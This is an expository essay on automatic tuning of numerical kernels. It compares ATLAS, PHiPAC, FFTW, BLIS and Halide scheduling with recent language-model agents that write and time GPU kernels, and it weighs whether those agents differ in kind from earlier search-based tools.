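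The timers are hard to get right. Whaley and Dongarra timed a vendor's matrix multiplication routine on 60 × 60 matrices, using a DEC AlphaStation 600. With the caches cleared beforehand, it ran at 148 million operations per second. When they packed the matrices together in memory, repeated the call five times and kept the best result, it ran at 443 million. Most programs call the routine with data that is not yet in cache, so a search based on the second method could choose the wrong version.

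The simplest way to vary code is to change a parameter, such as the tile size. Other changes need different source code, for example when only some processors have a combined multiply-and-add instruction. Experts can write several versions by hand and let the library time them all, or a code generator (a program that writes programs) can produce versions on request. A generator can cover far more possibilities, but it soon becomes so complicated that outsiders can hardly contribute to it. Whaley and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

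### How ATLAS tunes itself

ATLAS confines nearly everything that depends on the machine to one small kernel, which multiplies two square tiles that fit in the nearest cache. When a user installs ATLAS, it tunes this kernel in five steps.

1. It measures the nearest cache by making a fixed number of memory accesses over smaller and smaller areas. The largest jump in speed marks the size of the cache. ATLAS tries only powers of two, so it would probably record a 48-kilobyte cache as 32 kilobytes.
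2. It times short pieces of arithmetic to learn whether a combined multiply-add instruction works best, how long a result takes to become available, and roughly how many floating-point registers (the processor's own small storage) there are.
3. It uses these measurements to rule out versions that could not work well, such as tiles too big for the cache.
4. It generates the remaining versions in C, compiles them, times them and keeps the fastest. It saves each result in a file, so an interrupted search can continue where it stopped.
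5. It builds the full library around the winner. Fixed, hand-written code cuts large matrices into tiles, copies each tile into one continuous stretch of memory and calls the kernel on it. For small matrices the copying can cost more than it saves, so ATLAS also measures at what size it starts to pay.

In 2000 the whole process typically took one to two hours for each numerical precision.

The generator's most important settings are the tile size, the register block and the unrolling factor. The tile size, NB, is the number of rows and columns in each tile. The nearest cache needs to hold only one tile of A, two columns of B and one cache line of the result, because the kernel reuses the tile of A as it moves through the columns of B. Whaley and Dongarra call it a common misconception that three whole tiles have to fit, though Leiserson's fastest tiles were small enough that three did.

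The register block applies the same idea one level further in. The kernel keeps a small block of the result, MU rows by NU columns, in registers. At each step it loads MU numbers from A and NU numbers from B, and combines every one of the first with every one of the second. A 1 × 1 block needs two loads for one multiplication, while a 4 × 4 block gets 16 multiplications out of eight loads. Bigger blocks are better until the registers run out. Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, state the limit as

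MU × NU + MU + NU + Ls ≤ NR,

where NR is the number of floating-point registers. Ls is the number of registers set aside for products that have yet to be added to the result. The kernel needs them on processors without a combined multiply-add instruction, because a multiplication takes several cycles and the processor should do other work in the meantime.

The Alpha 21264 processor has 32 such registers, and ATLAS chose an Ls of 4 for it. A 4 × 4 block takes 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28 registers, which fits. A 5 × 4 block would take 20 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 33, one too many, so the compiler would have to keep moving a value out to memory and back. A 1 × 13 block fits, with 31 registers, but does only 13 multiplications for 14 loads. A 3 × 6 block also takes 31 registers and does 18 multiplications for 9 loads, the same ratio as 4 × 4. Yotov and colleagues measured the speeds and found 4 × 4 the fastest,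 with 3 × 6 close behind.

The unrolling factor, KU, is the number of steps of the innermost loop that the generator writes out in sequence before the program jumps back to the start of the loop. More unrolling reduces the time spent counting and jumping, but the longer code must still fit in the instruction cache. On the Alpha, ATLAS chose 72 × 72 tiles and wrote out all 72 steps.

ATLAS chooses its settings mostly one at a time instead of testing every combination. Version 3.6, which Yotov and colleagues studied, first tries tile sizes in multiples of 4 from 16 up to at most 80, each with no unrolling and with full unrolling. That makes 34 versions on the Alpha. It then keeps the best tile size and tries the 46 register blocks that satisfy the constraint. Testing the two groups in turn takes 80 timings, while testing all combinations would take 34 × 46 = 1,564. The shortcut can miss settings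 that work well only together. The procedure Whaley and colleagues describe reduces this risk by testing the tile sizes again once ATLAS has found the best register block.

*Finding a good NB*, part of ATLAS's guide for developers, explains that the cap of 80 is there for the programs that use the library. A larger tile may speed up multiplication slightly but slow down a program that calls it, because more of the work then falls outside full tiles, where the code is less efficient. Even with such limits, search times varied widely. Yotov and colleagues measured about nine minutes for the Alpha and more than eight hours for Intel's Itanium 2. On most machines, using formulas instead of a search worked nearly as well.

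### When the compiler changed

ATLAS can also gain from a change in software on the same chip. Sun's UltraSparc processor had 32 floating-point registers, but the first version of GCC available for it used an older instruction set in which C programs could reach only 16. ATLAS generates C code, so its best kernel on that machine used about 16 registers. After GCC's developers added the new instruction set, retuning ATLAS produced a kernel that used more registers.

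The register constraint gives an idea of the benefit. With 16 registers and an Ls of 4, the best block is 3 × 2, which does six multiplications for every five loads. With 32 registers it is 4 × 4, which does 16 for every eight, so each multiplication needs 40% fewer loads. Whaley and colleagues don't report how much faster the library became, but they emphasize the effort saved. Experts tuning by hand would have had to write two libraries, whereas ATLAS produced each one within hours of a fairly unsophisticated user getting the new hardware or compiler. It could do so because its generator could already produce larger register blocks and needed only a compiler that could use them.

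### The timings of 1998

Whaley and Dongarra tested ATLAS on 17 machines. The table gives the results for multiplying 500 × 500 matrices of eight-byte numbers, in millions of operations per second, with the caches cleared first. In a separate run on seven of the machines, they also timed the standard Fortran version of the BLAS, a plain reference program written with no attempt at speed.

| Machine | ATLAS | Vendor library | ATLAS ÷ vendor | ATLAS ÷ compiled Fortran | ATLAS's share of peak rate |
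|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP 9000/735 | 128.9 | 42.6 | 3.03 | | 52% |
| SGI R5000 | 106.5 | 68.1 | 1.56 | 7.5 | 30% |
| IBM PowerPC 604 | 98.7 | 70.5 | 1.40 | | 44% |
| DEC AlphaStation 255 | 165.5 | 141.1 | 1.17 | | 55% |
| DEC AlphaStation 600 | 323.4 | 290.7 | 1.11 | 3.7 | 61% |
| SGI R4600 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 1.10 | | 62% |
| Intel Pentium II | 201.3 | 184.3 | 1.09 | 9.6 | 67% |
| SGI R10000 | 322.1 | 312.7 | 1.03 | 3.2 | 83% |
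| HP PA8000 | 581.0 | 567.6 | 1.02 | 15.4 | 81% |
| Intel Pentium Pro | 145.2 | 146.0 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 73% |
| Sun Ultra2 2170 | 222.1 | 226.2 | 0.98 | | 66% |
| IBM Power2 | 471.7 | 480.8 | 0.98 | 2.9 | 87% |
| SGI R8000 | 291.5 | 297.1 | 0.98 | | 81% |
| Sun MicroSPARC II | 21.8 | 23.1 | 0.94 | | 93% |
| Sun Ultra2 2200 | 266.0 | 290.3 | 0.92 | | 67% |
| DCG LX (Alpha 21164a) | 585.8 | none | | | 55% |
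| Intel Pentium MMX | 71.9 | none | | | 48% |

ATLAS beat the vendor's library on nine of 15 machines and came within 9% of it on the other six. Its threefold lead on the HP 9000/735 means little, because Whaley and Dongarra had no access to HP's best library for that machine and used a more general one. Excluding that machine, ATLAS was 8% faster on average, and most of that lead came from the SGI R5000 and the PowerPC 604. On the R5000 it reached only 30% of the peak rate, so its large lead there was probably due more to weaknesses in SGI's library than to the quality of ATLAS. Overall, the results suggest that ATLAS roughly matched the experts. That is still impressive for a program that needs an hour or two per machine, and it is enough to support the argument from changing hardware. The test shows that one generator suited many different designs, but because the machines were all in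 use at about the same time, it could not show whether the generator would suit the designs of ten years later.

ATLAS was between 2.9 and 15.4 times as fast as compiled Fortran, and about six times as fast on average. If compilers made code 4% faster each year, they would take about 46 years to match the average gain. But the gain comes only once on each machine, and compiled Fortran is an easy baseline.

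Much of the gain disappears in a larger program, as Amdahl's formula predicts. Whaley and Dongarra also timed LU factorization, a standard step in solving systems of linear equations. On the Pentium II, ATLAS's multiplication was 9.6 times as fast as compiled Fortran, but factorizing a 500 × 500 matrix became only 3.1 times as fast. Intel's library factorized the matrix faster than ATLAS did, at 145.5 million operations per second against 130.7, even though its multiplication was slower. This is probably because the ATLAS version still used plain Fortran for vector operations.

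### Why matrices gain more than vectors

Tuning helps most when a program uses the same data many times. Multiplying a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by a vector takes two million operations on about a million numbers. The program uses each number in the matrix only once, so it has to fetch the whole matrix from memory however it arranges the work. Multiplying two such matrices takes two billion operations on three million numbers, counting the result, so tiling can avoid far more repeated reads.

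The BLAS has three levels that reflect this difference, and Whaley and colleagues roughly estimate what tuning gains at each. Routines that combine two vectors gain 0 to 15%, since their loops are simple enough for an ordinary compiler to handle well. Routines that combine a matrix and a vector gain 10 to 300%, mostly because tiling lets them reuse the vector. Routines that combine two matrices, which are very common in scientific computing, can become faster by orders of magnitude.

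All the matrix-matrix routines can share one tuned kernel, because they consist largely of ordinary matrix multiplication. On the Sun Ultra2 2200, where ATLAS's ordinary multiplication did worst against the vendor's, ATLAS multiplied by a triangular matrix at 262.5 million operations per second, compared with 122.9 million for Sun's library. Whaley and colleagues blame such gaps on vendors, who tune some routines carefully and neglect others that their customers may need just as much.

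### PHiPAC and FFTW

Two projects had used the method before ATLAS. PHiPAC, from Berkeley, was the first to apply it to matrix multiplication. Bilmes, Asanović and colleagues (1997), in *Optimizing Matrix Multiply using PHiPAC*, tried all the register blocks that might fit, in random order, and then 125 combinations of tile dimensions around the size at which three tiles fill the cache. They also considered more sophisticated search orders, such as simulated annealing, but these weren't worth the added complexity. PHiPAC reached about 90% of the peak rate on five workstations, though its timings left out much of the time spent fetching data from memory. Bilmes and colleagues reported that writing a generator and its search scripts took less effort than hand-tuning one routine for one machine. If that is generally true, automatic tuning saves effort even on the first machine.

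PHiPAC's installation usually took days, because it tuned separate code for each way the matrices might be laid out in memory. ATLAS copies the matrices into one standard layout, so it has only one kernel to tune. Whaley and Dongarra thought that PHiPAC would probably be faster for very small matrices, where copying wastes time.

FFTW, from MIT, computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. A program can split a large transform into smaller ones in many ways. In *FFTW*, Frigo and Johnson describe how the program times many of these plans when a user first asks for a transform of a given size. To save time, it reuses the best plan for a small transform when that transform is part of a larger one. That plan may not be the best there, since the contents of the cache differ, but the shortcut worked well in practice. For a transform of 1,024 numbers, the best split was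 8 × 8 × 16 on an UltraSPARC and 32 × 32 on an Alpha, and Frigo and Johnson had no theory that predicted either. In another test, the plan with the fewest arithmetic operations was not the fastest. On an IBM RS/6000, FFTW ranged from 55% faster than IBM's own library to 12% slower, depending on the size of the transform.

### What ATLAS assumes

Whaley and colleagues say that, to work well, ATLAS needs an adequate C compiler and fast memory close to the processor, preferably both registers and a nearest-level cache. The compiler matters more. It doesn't have to be excellent, since the generator does much of the compiler's work, but it must use the registers properly and must not rearrange code that is already good.

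ATLAS ran slowly on two of the machines that Whaley and Dongarra tried. On Intel's i860 it stayed below 12 million operations per second, while the vendor's library exceeded 40 million. Rewriting the kernel in Fortran brought it close to the vendor's speed, so the C compiler was almost certainly the cause. On the Cray T3E, ATLAS reached about 400 million, far less than the vendor's library. It ran well on other machines with the same Alpha processor, but the T3E lacked their third level of cache and had a different compiler, and Whaley and Dongarra could not tell which difference slowed it down.

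ATLAS is also limited by its generator, which can only produce the kinds of code its developers foresaw. Users can get around this by writing a kernel by hand, which ATLAS times and uses throughout the library if it beats the generated one (Whaley, 2012). One well-written kernel can speed up all the matrix-matrix routines. But somebody with the necessary skill has to write it for each new kind of chip, which is the work that ATLAS was meant to replace. Libraries written by such experts later overtook ATLAS.

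## The view that language models differ in kind from earlier tools

In 2025 and 2026, engineers at Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA argued that language models are not confined, as ATLAS is, to the kinds of code that a tool's developers foresaw. Their argument has four premises:

1. Earlier tools searched a space that people had defined.
2. A language model can write any program, so it can change the data layout, the algorithm or the tuning tool itself.
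3. A language model carries knowledge from one chip and one problem to the next.
4. The kernels get faster as language models improve, without new work on the tuner.

If all four are true, gains can continue after the search of a fixed space has run out.

*KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) says that autotuners work well when people fix the parameters in advance, but "are less effective when improvements require structural code edits". Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) goes further and calls the company's system of the same name "a fundamental shift". To write kernels for Meta's own chips, which no public model has seen in training, the system looks up the chips' manuals as it works. It also saves successful techniques for later problems. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists as a limitation that the quality of its final kernels depends on the underlying model, but this also suggests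 that a better model would produce faster kernels.

### The loop of writing, testing and timing

KernelBrain, KernelEvolve and AVO all use much the same loop, which starts from a kernel, a trusted reference program and a set of test inputs.

1. The model reads the current code, earlier results and notes about the chip, and writes a new version.
2. The system compiles the new version. If that fails, the error message goes back to the model.
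3. The system runs the kernel on the test inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference program.
4. If the outputs match, the system times the kernel on the chip.
5. A profiler, which reads counters built into the chip, shows what held the kernel back, such as waiting for memory.
6. The model receives the timings and the profiler's findings, and writes the next version.

In Meta's system, the loop ends when the kernel reaches a target speed, the budget runs out or progress stalls. Many systems use an evolutionary method, keeping a population of kernels and developing the most promising ones further. Che and Peng time each new kernel briefly, then measure only the best ones thoroughly, because quality varies so much. For one attention kernel, the fastest first-round version scored 30.9 times as high as the slowest.

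Most of Meta's system is familiar from ATLAS. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the research paper on the system, describes its loop as having four parts: a rule for choosing which kernel to work on, an operation that changes it, a score and a stopping rule. ATLAS has the same four parts. It starts from the best settings found so far, changes one group of them, scores each version by its running time and stops at the end of its list.

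ATLAS's loop uses only the running time of each version it tries, while a language model's loop can also use text explaining why a version was slow. Checking the outputs also matters more with a language model, because the model can write a different wrong program every time, whereas ATLAS's developers can fix a bug in its generator once.

Chen and colleagues also let the model run the loop. In earlier evolutionary systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a new version comes from

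Generate(Sample(P)),

where P is the collection of earlier versions, Sample is a fixed rule for picking some of them and Generate is the language model. AVO replaces this with

Agent(P, K, f),

where K is a library of documents and existing kernels, and f is the program that tests and times. The agent decides what to read, what to change and when to test. In one seven-day run it tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. It still needed supervision from a separate mechanism that notices when progress stalls and suggests new directions. Without that mechanism, the best kernels in two 24-hour tests took 1.9 and 1.5 times as long to run.

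### The case that the model is only a better proposer

On the opposing view, a language model improves the first step in an old loop of proposing code and timing it. Its proposals are still timed the same way and limited by the same hardware, and the model assembles them from expert code in its training data.

PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* is good evidence for this view. It reports a test on Helion, a language for writing kernels. Helion normally chooses tile sizes and similar settings by a statistical search. PyTorch's developers let a language model choose the same settings in 33 cases. The model tried about 55 versions per kernel and took 39 seconds, compared with 546 versions and 261 seconds for the usual search. The resulting kernels took 0.9% longer to run on average. The model could only choose settings, so the test does not show what happens when a model may rewrite the kernel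 itself, which is where supporters expect the difference.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, question whether even that freedom is as large as it sounds. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with a simpler method that asks a model for many programs in rounds and shows it a random selection of the earlier ones that ran. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, the simpler method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

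How people formulated the problem made a bigger difference. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated it, every method reached 0.3482. They conclude that current systems have only "a confined form of open-endedness", because experts still define what the systems search.

Results for kernels may differ from those for mathematical bounds. Chen and colleagues gave AVO and three evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, equal time on three kernel tasks, and AVO did about 31% better than the best of the others. But they didn't test a simple method like the one Gideoni and colleagues used, so the two results don't directly conflict.

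The hardware limit depends on the algorithm, which weakens the objection based on that limit. Attention, the central operation in a language model, compares every item in a text with every other. For 32,768 items, each attention head (one part of the computation) produces a table of scores that takes up 2.1 gigabytes in two-byte numbers. Writing the table to an H100's memory and reading it back takes at least 1.28 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.56 (with 128 numbers per item). In 2022, researchers developed FlashAttention, which works in tiles and never stores the whole table, so the limit falls to 0.56 milliseconds. Tuning the tile sizes of the older method could not have achieved this. A tool that can rewrite the algorithm can therefore lower the limit, though the new limit then applies.

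### Can a model leave the old search space?

The premise that people defined the earlier search spaces follows almost directly from how the tools were built. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) describes how people use Kernel Tuner, a typical autotuner. They supply a kernel, the settings to vary and any constraints, and the tool lists every valid combination. Superoptimizers come closest to an exception because they search exhaustively without a list of settings, but they can handle only short pieces of code. An older tool that produced a fast kernel with a structure its designers had not provided for would be evidence against the premise.

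People also influence what a language model searches, by choosing the task, the tests and the starting program. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) warns that a very strong starting program can limit the search to small adjustments. In one of its case studies, starting from a simple program led to a better result than starting from a stronger one.

The case that language models differ in kind from earlier tools depends on whether they find fast programs outside the spaces those tools searched. Their ability to write any program proves little, since a program that typed random characters could do so too. AVO's run on attention kernels provides one example for this view and one against it.

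- **A change of method.** Attention kernels process their input in blocks and must rescale earlier results whenever a running maximum rises. One version first checked whether rescaling was necessary, which made threads wait for each other. The agent's next version always rescales, multiplying by 1 if nothing has changed. Together with a lighter form of synchronization, this raised speed by 8.1% for one type of attention. An autotuner could have made the change only if its designers had already thought of both methods.
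- **A change of settings.** The chip divides 2,048 registers among 16 groups of threads. AVO's kernel at first followed an expert-written one, FlashAttention-4, and gave 192 registers to each of eight groups, 80 to each of four and 48 to each of the other four. The profiler showed that the groups with 80 were running short, so the agent changed the numbers to 184, 88 and 56, which use up the same total. Speed rose by 2.1%. An ordinary autotuner could have found this if someone had offered it the three numbers as settings.

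If most gains were of the second type, an autotuner with a few added settings could match the models' kernels, which would count against the premise.

Models can also change the tool. In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels in a special language and extend that language and its compiler. When the same failure keeps occurring, the agents turn it into a new automatic check, and when the language can't express a useful technique, they add an operation for it. People still approve the changes. In *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, by contrast, a model writes new search algorithms for Kernel Tuner but does not change the user's list of settings.

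A remaining objection is that models only recombine expert code. According to The Decoder, the most effective kernels that a Stanford team generated with language models used established techniques. AVO's agent could read the source code of FlashAttention-4. When Chen and colleagues removed the whole document library in tests on two other kernels, running times rose by only 2% and 14%, but the model had presumably seen similar code in training. Ye and colleagues withheld all existing low-level code for one task, and their agents still beat a tuned kernel by 14% in the median of three runs. Those agents had no reference code to copy, but they could still have reproduced code memorized in training.

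People who tune kernels also recombine known techniques, so recombination is not a weakness in itself. It matters because it suggests that the gains would end once models had applied every known technique to every kernel. Further progress would then have to wait for people to invent new techniques. The objection would no longer be convincing if experts began adopting model-generated techniques that nobody could trace to earlier code.

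### Leaving correctness to the compiler

Some researchers take a middle position and restrict the model to choosing steps in a compiler's schedule language. The programmer states what to compute, and a separate schedule sets the order, grouping and placement of the computations. Andrew Adams (2025) writes in *Decoupling Performance and Correctness with User-Schedulable Languages* that the core guarantee of such languages is that changing the schedule does not change the output. *Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (2026) reports a proof that every valid schedule in Halide, a language Adams worked on, gives the same result as the original algorithm.

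Adams listed as a drawback of these languages that "LLMs are bad at generating code for them", but ended the talk by asking whether an AI agent should write the schedule. Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, tried this with COMPILOT. Their model proposes combinations of nine loop transformations, such as tiling or swapping two loops, and a compiler checks that each proposal preserves the program's meaning before applying and timing it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 31% of proposals were malformed and another 33% failed the compiler's check.

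The compiler rejected these proposals, so they wasted time but did no harm. When Merouani and colleagues had models write C code directly, the average speedup was 14 to 16% lower, and 17.9% of the versions that passed the first comparison of outputs gave wrong results on other inputs. To keep the compiler's guarantee, the model must again search a space that people define. COMPILOT barely sped up a few programs, including Cholesky factorization, and Merouani and colleagues suspect that these needed transformations outside the nine.

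In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve existing schedules for TVM, a compiler for neural networks. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each produced correct results in about 46% of attempts, which gives Adams's remark some support. However, they had to use a notation that Tang and colleagues had devised, and a much smaller model trained on that notation was correct 92% of the time. *AutoPass* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for LLVM, with a model editing the list of compiler passes and fixed checks validating each edit.

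The choice of language can help even without a full guarantee. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* argues that searching in a compact language is more productive than generating code freely, provided the model can learn the language from its prompt.

### What carries over to the next problem

ATLAS keeps its generator when it moves to a new machine but has to repeat the search. *Efficient Construction of Large Search Spaces for Auto-Tuning* (2025) describes the same problem for autotuners in general, whose search spaces can contain billions of versions. A language model starts with what it learned in training, and the system around it can add documents and records of earlier searches.

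| Tool | Who defines the space | What it searches | What judges a version | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Its developers | Tile size, register block, unrolling and a few other settings | Timer | The generator |
| TVM's search | Its developers, through a schedule language and rules | Schedules for a given computation | Cost model, then timer | The language and rules |
| COMPILOT | Its developers, who chose nine transformations | Sequences of transformations | Compiler's check, then timer | The model's general knowledge |
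| KernelEvolve | Nobody lists the versions, but people set the task and tests | Whole kernels in several languages | Comparison of outputs, timer and profiler | The model's knowledge, documents, saved techniques and kernels |
| AVO | As for KernelEvolve | Whole kernels | Comparison of outputs, timer and profiler | The model's knowledge, documents and earlier kernels |
| CAKE | People and agents, who extend the language | Kernels in CAKE's language | Automatic checks, cost model, comparison of outputs and timer | The model's knowledge, the language, many of the checks and saved techniques |

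AVO's agent spent seven days developing an attention kernel, then adapted it in 30 minutes to a variant called grouped-query attention. That is a large saving, but the two kernels are closely related and ran on the same chip, so a human expert would also have reused much of the code.

Moving to another chip is a harder test. CAKE's language works on several generations of NVIDIA chips, but each generation needs its own instructions, rules and cost-model calibration. Ye and colleagues have not measured how much work it takes to move to another maker's chips. Meta plans four generations of its own chip in two years, and its engineers say they can now supply documents for a new chip instead of writing thousands of kernels by hand.

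Merouani and colleagues removed the processor's name, number of cores and cache sizes from the prompt and found no significant difference in speed, which suggests that models may use such information less than one would expect. The model may have relied on general rules, or it may have learned enough from the timings. The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also far weaker than the best models of 2026. A more direct test would compare a search that starts with lessons from older chips with one that starts from nothing. If both needed the same number of trials and ended at the same speed, the premise that models can carry knowledge from one chip to the next would be wrong.

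### Do better models make a better tuner unnecessary?

Merouani and colleagues ran COMPILOT with eight language models, and the average speedup after 30 trials ranged from 1.75 to 2.66. Several older models could not follow the required format, so some minimum ability is necessary. Beyond that level, a better model may add little when the search space is fixed. In PyTorch's test on Helion, kernels tuned by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed in speed by only a few percent.

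Several of the largest improvements came from new work on the tools around the model. Ye and colleagues used the same model throughout their comparison. It beat the tuned kernel by 14% when it wrote in CAKE's language, but its kernels reached a median of only 0.93 times the tuned kernel's speed when it wrote low-level code directly. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three runs each and the results overlapped. Tang and colleagues trained their small model on examples from TVM's own search, so its success also depended on an older tuner.

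To test the premise properly, researchers would put a newer model into an otherwise unchanged loop that allows any program, and choose kernels that still run much slower than the hardware allows. If the newer model's kernels were no faster than the older model's, the premise would fail.

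## Does search over a fixed set of choices run out?

The case for language models depends partly on the claim that older tools stop finding faster code once they have searched the choices their designers gave them. Matrix multiplication is a good test of this claim, since researchers have compared the results of ATLAS's search with formulas and with hand-written libraries. Tools for image processing and neural networks provide further evidence, because their designers repeatedly widened the set of choices and measured the effect.

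### Replacing ATLAS's search with formulas

To test how much ATLAS's search contributes, Yotov and colleagues replaced it with formulas. These calculated the tile size, the register block and the other settings from only a few facts about the hardware, such as the size of the nearest cache and the number of registers. The code generator stayed the same, so any difference in speed had to come from the settings.

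The table compares the formula-based kernel with the one the search found. Yotov and colleagues also worked out what the formulas had missed on five processors and corrected them.

| Processor | First formulas compared with search | Corrected formulas compared with search |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 21264 | 7% slower | |
| IBM Power 3 | 3% slower | |
| IBM Power 4 | 2% slower | |
| SGI R12K | 4% slower | |
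| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 17% faster | |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 55% slower | about the same |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 38% slower | about the same |
| AMD Athlon MP | 20% slower | slightly faster |
| Intel Pentium III | 6% slower | slightly faster |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 40% slower | 3% slower |

The Itanium 2 cannot keep floating-point numbers in its nearest cache, so the 30 × 30 tile sized for that cache was far smaller than the 80 × 80 tile the search had used. On the AMD and Pentium processors, the problem was a shortage of registers. With only eight available, the first formulas gave a 2 × 1 block for the Opteron, while the search found 6 × 1. That block would seem to need at least 13 registers, for 6 results, 6 numbers from A and 1 from B. It worked because GCC rearranged the code to load the six numbers from A one after another into the same register, which reduced the total to 6 + 1 + 1 = 8.

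Yotov and colleagues turned this discovery into a rule that, on such chips, the block should be one column wide and have two fewer rows than there are registers. The search had found something that the theory of the time missed, but people no longer needed the search once they understood what it had found. The corrected results are weaker evidence than the first ones, though, because the corrections came from studying the search's choices on the same machines.

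If a quick calculation comes within a few percent of what hours of timing can find, a longer search over the same settings probably has little left to gain. On the Pentium 4, for example, Yotov and colleagues varied only the register block, and the best kernel ran at 1.6 billion operations per second, about 7% faster than the roughly 1.5 billion of the kernel from ATLAS's search.

The Pentium 4 also had vector instructions that process two eight-byte numbers at once, but neither ATLAS's generator nor the C compilers for the chip used them. Kernels that experts wrote by hand with these instructions ran at 3.3 billion operations per second, 2.2 times as fast as the generated code. ATLAS could not have closed that gap by searching longer, because the faster kernels were outside its search space.

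Even a limit on one setting could slow the code considerably. On the UltraSPARC IIIi, ATLAS wrongly measured the nearest cache as 16 kilobytes instead of 64, and its best kernel ran at about 940 million operations per second. The formulas used the correct size and produced a kernel that ran at about 1,100 million. A kernel with 208 × 208 tiles, sized for the second-level cache but far above ATLAS's cap of 80, ran at about 1,380 million.

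### How GotoBLAS, OpenBLAS and BLIS overtook ATLAS

Kazushige Goto wrote some of the fast kernels that ATLAS used on the Alpha. His own library, GotoBLAS, which other developers now maintain as OpenBLAS, structures the code around the kernel differently. It keeps a different piece of the data at each level of memory, whereas ATLAS uses square tiles sized for the nearest cache. GotoBLAS keeps a small block of the result in registers, a narrow strip of B in the nearest cache, a large block of A in the second-level cache and, if the chip has a third-level cache, a larger panel of B there.

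On Intel's Sandy Bridge processor, the block of A holds 96 × 256 = 24,576 numbers, while ATLAS's largest tile holds 6,400. Low, Igual and colleagues write in *Analytical Modeling is Enough for High Performance BLIS* that hand-written libraries of this design are almost always faster than ATLAS, even when ATLAS also uses a hand-written kernel. If so, the structure around the kernel must explain part of the difference. Several of these researchers help develop BLIS, which competes with ATLAS, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

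BLIS uses the same design as GotoBLAS but needs much less hand-written code. For each new chip, an expert writes only a tiny micro-kernel, and the loops around it are ordinary C code with a few sizes to set. Low and colleagues calculate these sizes from the processor's specifications.

They begin with the register block, which has mr rows and nr columns. It must contain enough results to keep the processor busy while each multiplication and addition finishes:

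mr × nr ≥ v × L × f.

Here v is the number of values in a vector register, L is the number of cycles a multiplication and an addition take together, and f is the number of such vector operations the processor can start per cycle. For Sandy Bridge, v = 4, L = 5 + 3 = 8 and f = 1, so the block needs at least 32 results. The formulas give 8 × 4, because the block should be nearly square, with one side a multiple of 4.

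The next size, kc, is the length of the strips of A and B that the micro-kernel multiplies. Sandy Bridge's nearest cache has eight 4-kilobyte sections. A strip of A is 8 rows high and a strip of B is 4 columns wide, so A's strip needs twice as much space. Low and colleagues assign four sections to A and two to B, which leaves two for the entries of the result. A's four sections hold 16,384 bytes, and each step along its strip uses eight 8-byte numbers, so kc = 16,384 / 64 = 256.

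Experts who tuned BLIS by hand, without knowing about the formulas, had also chosen 8 × 4 and 256. Low and colleagues compared the calculated and hand-tuned values on four processors, and these three sizes matched on all of them. The one clear disagreement with BLIS was the height of the block of A on AMD's Kaveri, where the calculated value made the program 2% slower. OpenBLAS used an 8 × 2 register block on the Kaveri, while the formulas gave 4 × 6. A search program by OpenBLAS's developers had chosen 6 × 4, which suggests that the formulas were right and the hand-tuned block was not the best.

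The tests covered only one processor core and eight-byte numbers, but they compared the formulas with some of the fastest libraries available, which Yotov and colleagues could not do with ATLAS's generator. Searching over sizes can find almost no further improvement for matrix multiplication on these chips. The large gains after ATLAS came from people who reorganized the loops or used instructions that its generator lacked.

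Formulas work well here because a single algorithm has only a few sizes to set. Yotov and colleagues left open whether formulas would also work for a tool like FFTW, which chooses among whole algorithms.

### Halide's division between algorithm and schedule

Image processing involves far more choices about structure. A program may pass a photograph through dozens of stages, and someone has to decide how much of each stage to compute before starting the next. In Halide, the schedule specifies these decisions.

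Adams explains this with a simple blur, which adds each pixel to its neighbours, first horizontally and then vertically:

```
across(x, y) = image(x-1, y) + image(x, y) + image(x+1, y)
blur(x, y)   = across(x, y-1) + across(x, y) + across(x, y+1)
```

The two lines don't specify the order of the work. The program can compute all the horizontal sums first, which takes only four additions per pixel in total. But it then has to store a whole intermediate image, and if the image is large, its start will have left the cache by the time the second stage needs it. Alternatively, the program can store no intermediate sums and recompute three horizontal sums for every blurred pixel, which takes 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 additions.

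Adams's schedule is a compromise:

1. Divide the blurred image into tiles 32 pixels wide and 8 high, and let different cores work on different rows of tiles.
2. Within each tile, compute eight pixels at a time with vector instructions.
3. Compute a row of horizontal sums only when the blur needs it. A tile needs ten such rows, because the blur also uses the row above the tile and the row below it.
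4. Keep only four rows of sums at a time and overwrite the oldest.

Neighbouring tiles repeat some work at their shared edges, so each tile computes 320 horizontal sums for 256 pixels. That comes to (320 × 2 + 256 × 2) / 256 = 4.5 additions per pixel, close to the minimum of four. Each tile also needs temporary storage for only 128 numbers, few enough to stay in the nearest cache. The programmer can move the program to another machine by changing the schedule, without changing the two lines above.

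### What Halide's schedulers gained from more choices

Writing a good schedule takes an expert, so researchers tried to automate that too. A first attempt in 2013 timed randomly altered schedules and could take days. In 2016 Ravi Teja Mullapudi and colleagues produced a much quicker scheduler that estimated speed with a simple model, without running the program. However, it considered only one level of tiles and followed fixed rules for parallel work, vector instructions and unrolling. Its search space did not contain Adams's schedule for the blur, because the scheduler had no way to keep a few rows and overwrite the oldest.

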